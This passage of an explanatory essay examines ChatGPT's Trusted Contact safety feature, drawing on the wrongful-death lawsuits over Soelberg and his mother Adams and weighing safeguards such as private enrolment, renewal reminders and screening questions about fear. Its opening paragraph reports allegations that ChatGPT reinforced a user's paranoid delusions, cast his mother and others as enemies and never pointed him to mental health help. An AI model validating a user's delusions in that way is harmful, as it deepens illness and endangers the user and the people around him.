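Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions and told him that his mother was watching him (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). The estate also alleged that ChatGPT portrayed the people around him as enemies and never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits of the allegations.

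Soelberg's estate later brought a second case in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the first case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death, and the second whether it contributed to the suicide of Soelberg, her son. In April 2026, a judge refused to halt the second case while the first continued. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the ruling addressed whether the cases overlapped too much to run together. It did not decide whether the allegations were true.

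Trusted Contact did not exist when Adams died, and it might not have helped. Collins and colleagues report that the public chats contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. If the missing chats also contained no talk of suicide, today's feature would not have triggered an alert, because it does not look for delusions.

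Suppose, though, that Soelberg had named his mother, Adams, as his trusted contact while he was well, and that she had later received an alert. It might have told her that he was seriously ill, which she may not have fully understood. According to the lawsuit, she did not know that ChatGPT was portraying her to her son as a threat, so she could not guard against it. But a message asking her to check on him would have sent her towards him. If ChatGPT had warned him that it might contact her, the warning could also have seemed to confirm his belief that she was monitoring him.

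If a user has described their trusted contact in chats as a spy or poisoner, the contact may be in danger, and the reviewer should not send them the usual request to get in touch with the user. The service could alert a second contact or a crisis team instead. If there are signs of a threat to the contact, the service should warn them not to approach the user alone and tell them how to get urgent help. OpenAI's published steps include no such exception.

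This policy would sometimes frighten a harmless user's family, and involving emergency services carries its own risks. Reviewers would also have to recognize when a user is writing about the contact, since the user may write "my mother" while the contact is listed only by name. A mention of a relative in a delusion should not by itself lead to a warning about violence, because most people with delusions never seriously hurt anyone, but it is enough reason to choose a different person to check on the user.

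### Safeguards and what they cost

No safeguard can reliably detect coercion from a settings page, but several could make misuse harder.

The first change should be private enrolment. ChatGPT could ask for the account password before accepting a new contact, then later show the user a private notice naming that person. The password check would stop someone who had found the laptop open, but not a partner who knew the password, and it would add a step for users who are already struggling to finish the process. The notice would be safer inside ChatGPT than in an email, which might reach an inbox the partner reads, although the partner could see it in ChatGPT too.

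To catch relationships that have changed, ChatGPT could show users their contact's name every six months and ask whether they still want that person. If a user doesn't answer several reminders, the arrangement could expire, and the contact could receive the same neutral message sent whenever an arrangement expires. This would let a frightened user end the arrangement without drawing attention, but someone becoming depressed may also ignore the reminders and lose an alert they still need. Users with a crisis plan could agree on a different renewal date with their clinician.

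Some people would be safer naming a professional or a peer supporter than anyone at home. The rules don't appear to exclude either, but OpenAI suggests a relative or close friend, and a nurse or domestic abuse adviser may be unable to accept. Professionals go off duty, change jobs and may have to record or report what they learn. A peer supporter may understand the user better than a relative would, but could find a midnight alert distressing, particularly if they have attempted suicide themselves. With a staffed team, users wouldn't depend on one person, but someone would have to pay for it and users would have to trust an organisation they may not know.

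OpenAI could at least allow a second contact, so that a user doesn't have to choose between a loving but unreliable brother and a support worker who is available only on weekdays. More people would then learn that the user may be suicidal. An abuser could also demand to be one of the contacts, but that would no longer automatically exclude everyone else.

Asking users about fear would probably protect them most for the effort involved. McManus and colleagues (2022) recommend that professionals ask people in suicidal distress about partner violence. ChatGPT could ask at enrolment whether the user feels afraid of the proposed contact, and ask again after a flag whether it would be safe for that person to know. If the user says it would be unsafe, the service should withhold the notice and offer another contact, a domestic abuse helpline or crisis support.

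The service could withhold an alert from a relative the user fears without deciding whether the fear is justified. A woman with a violent husband and a man with a delusion about his mother might both say they are afraid, and sending that relative to check on them would be unwise in either case. The man would still need help from someone else, because withholding the alert would not treat his illness.

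Some users would answer falsely if asked whether they feel safe with their contact. A woman whose controlling partner is watching may say she feels safe with him, and a suicidal man may claim to fear his brother so that his brother won't be alerted. The second problem is not entirely new, since users can already remove a contact at any time. ChatGPT should ask the question on a separate screen, offer a quick exit and keep the answer out of the chat history, where a partner could later find it.
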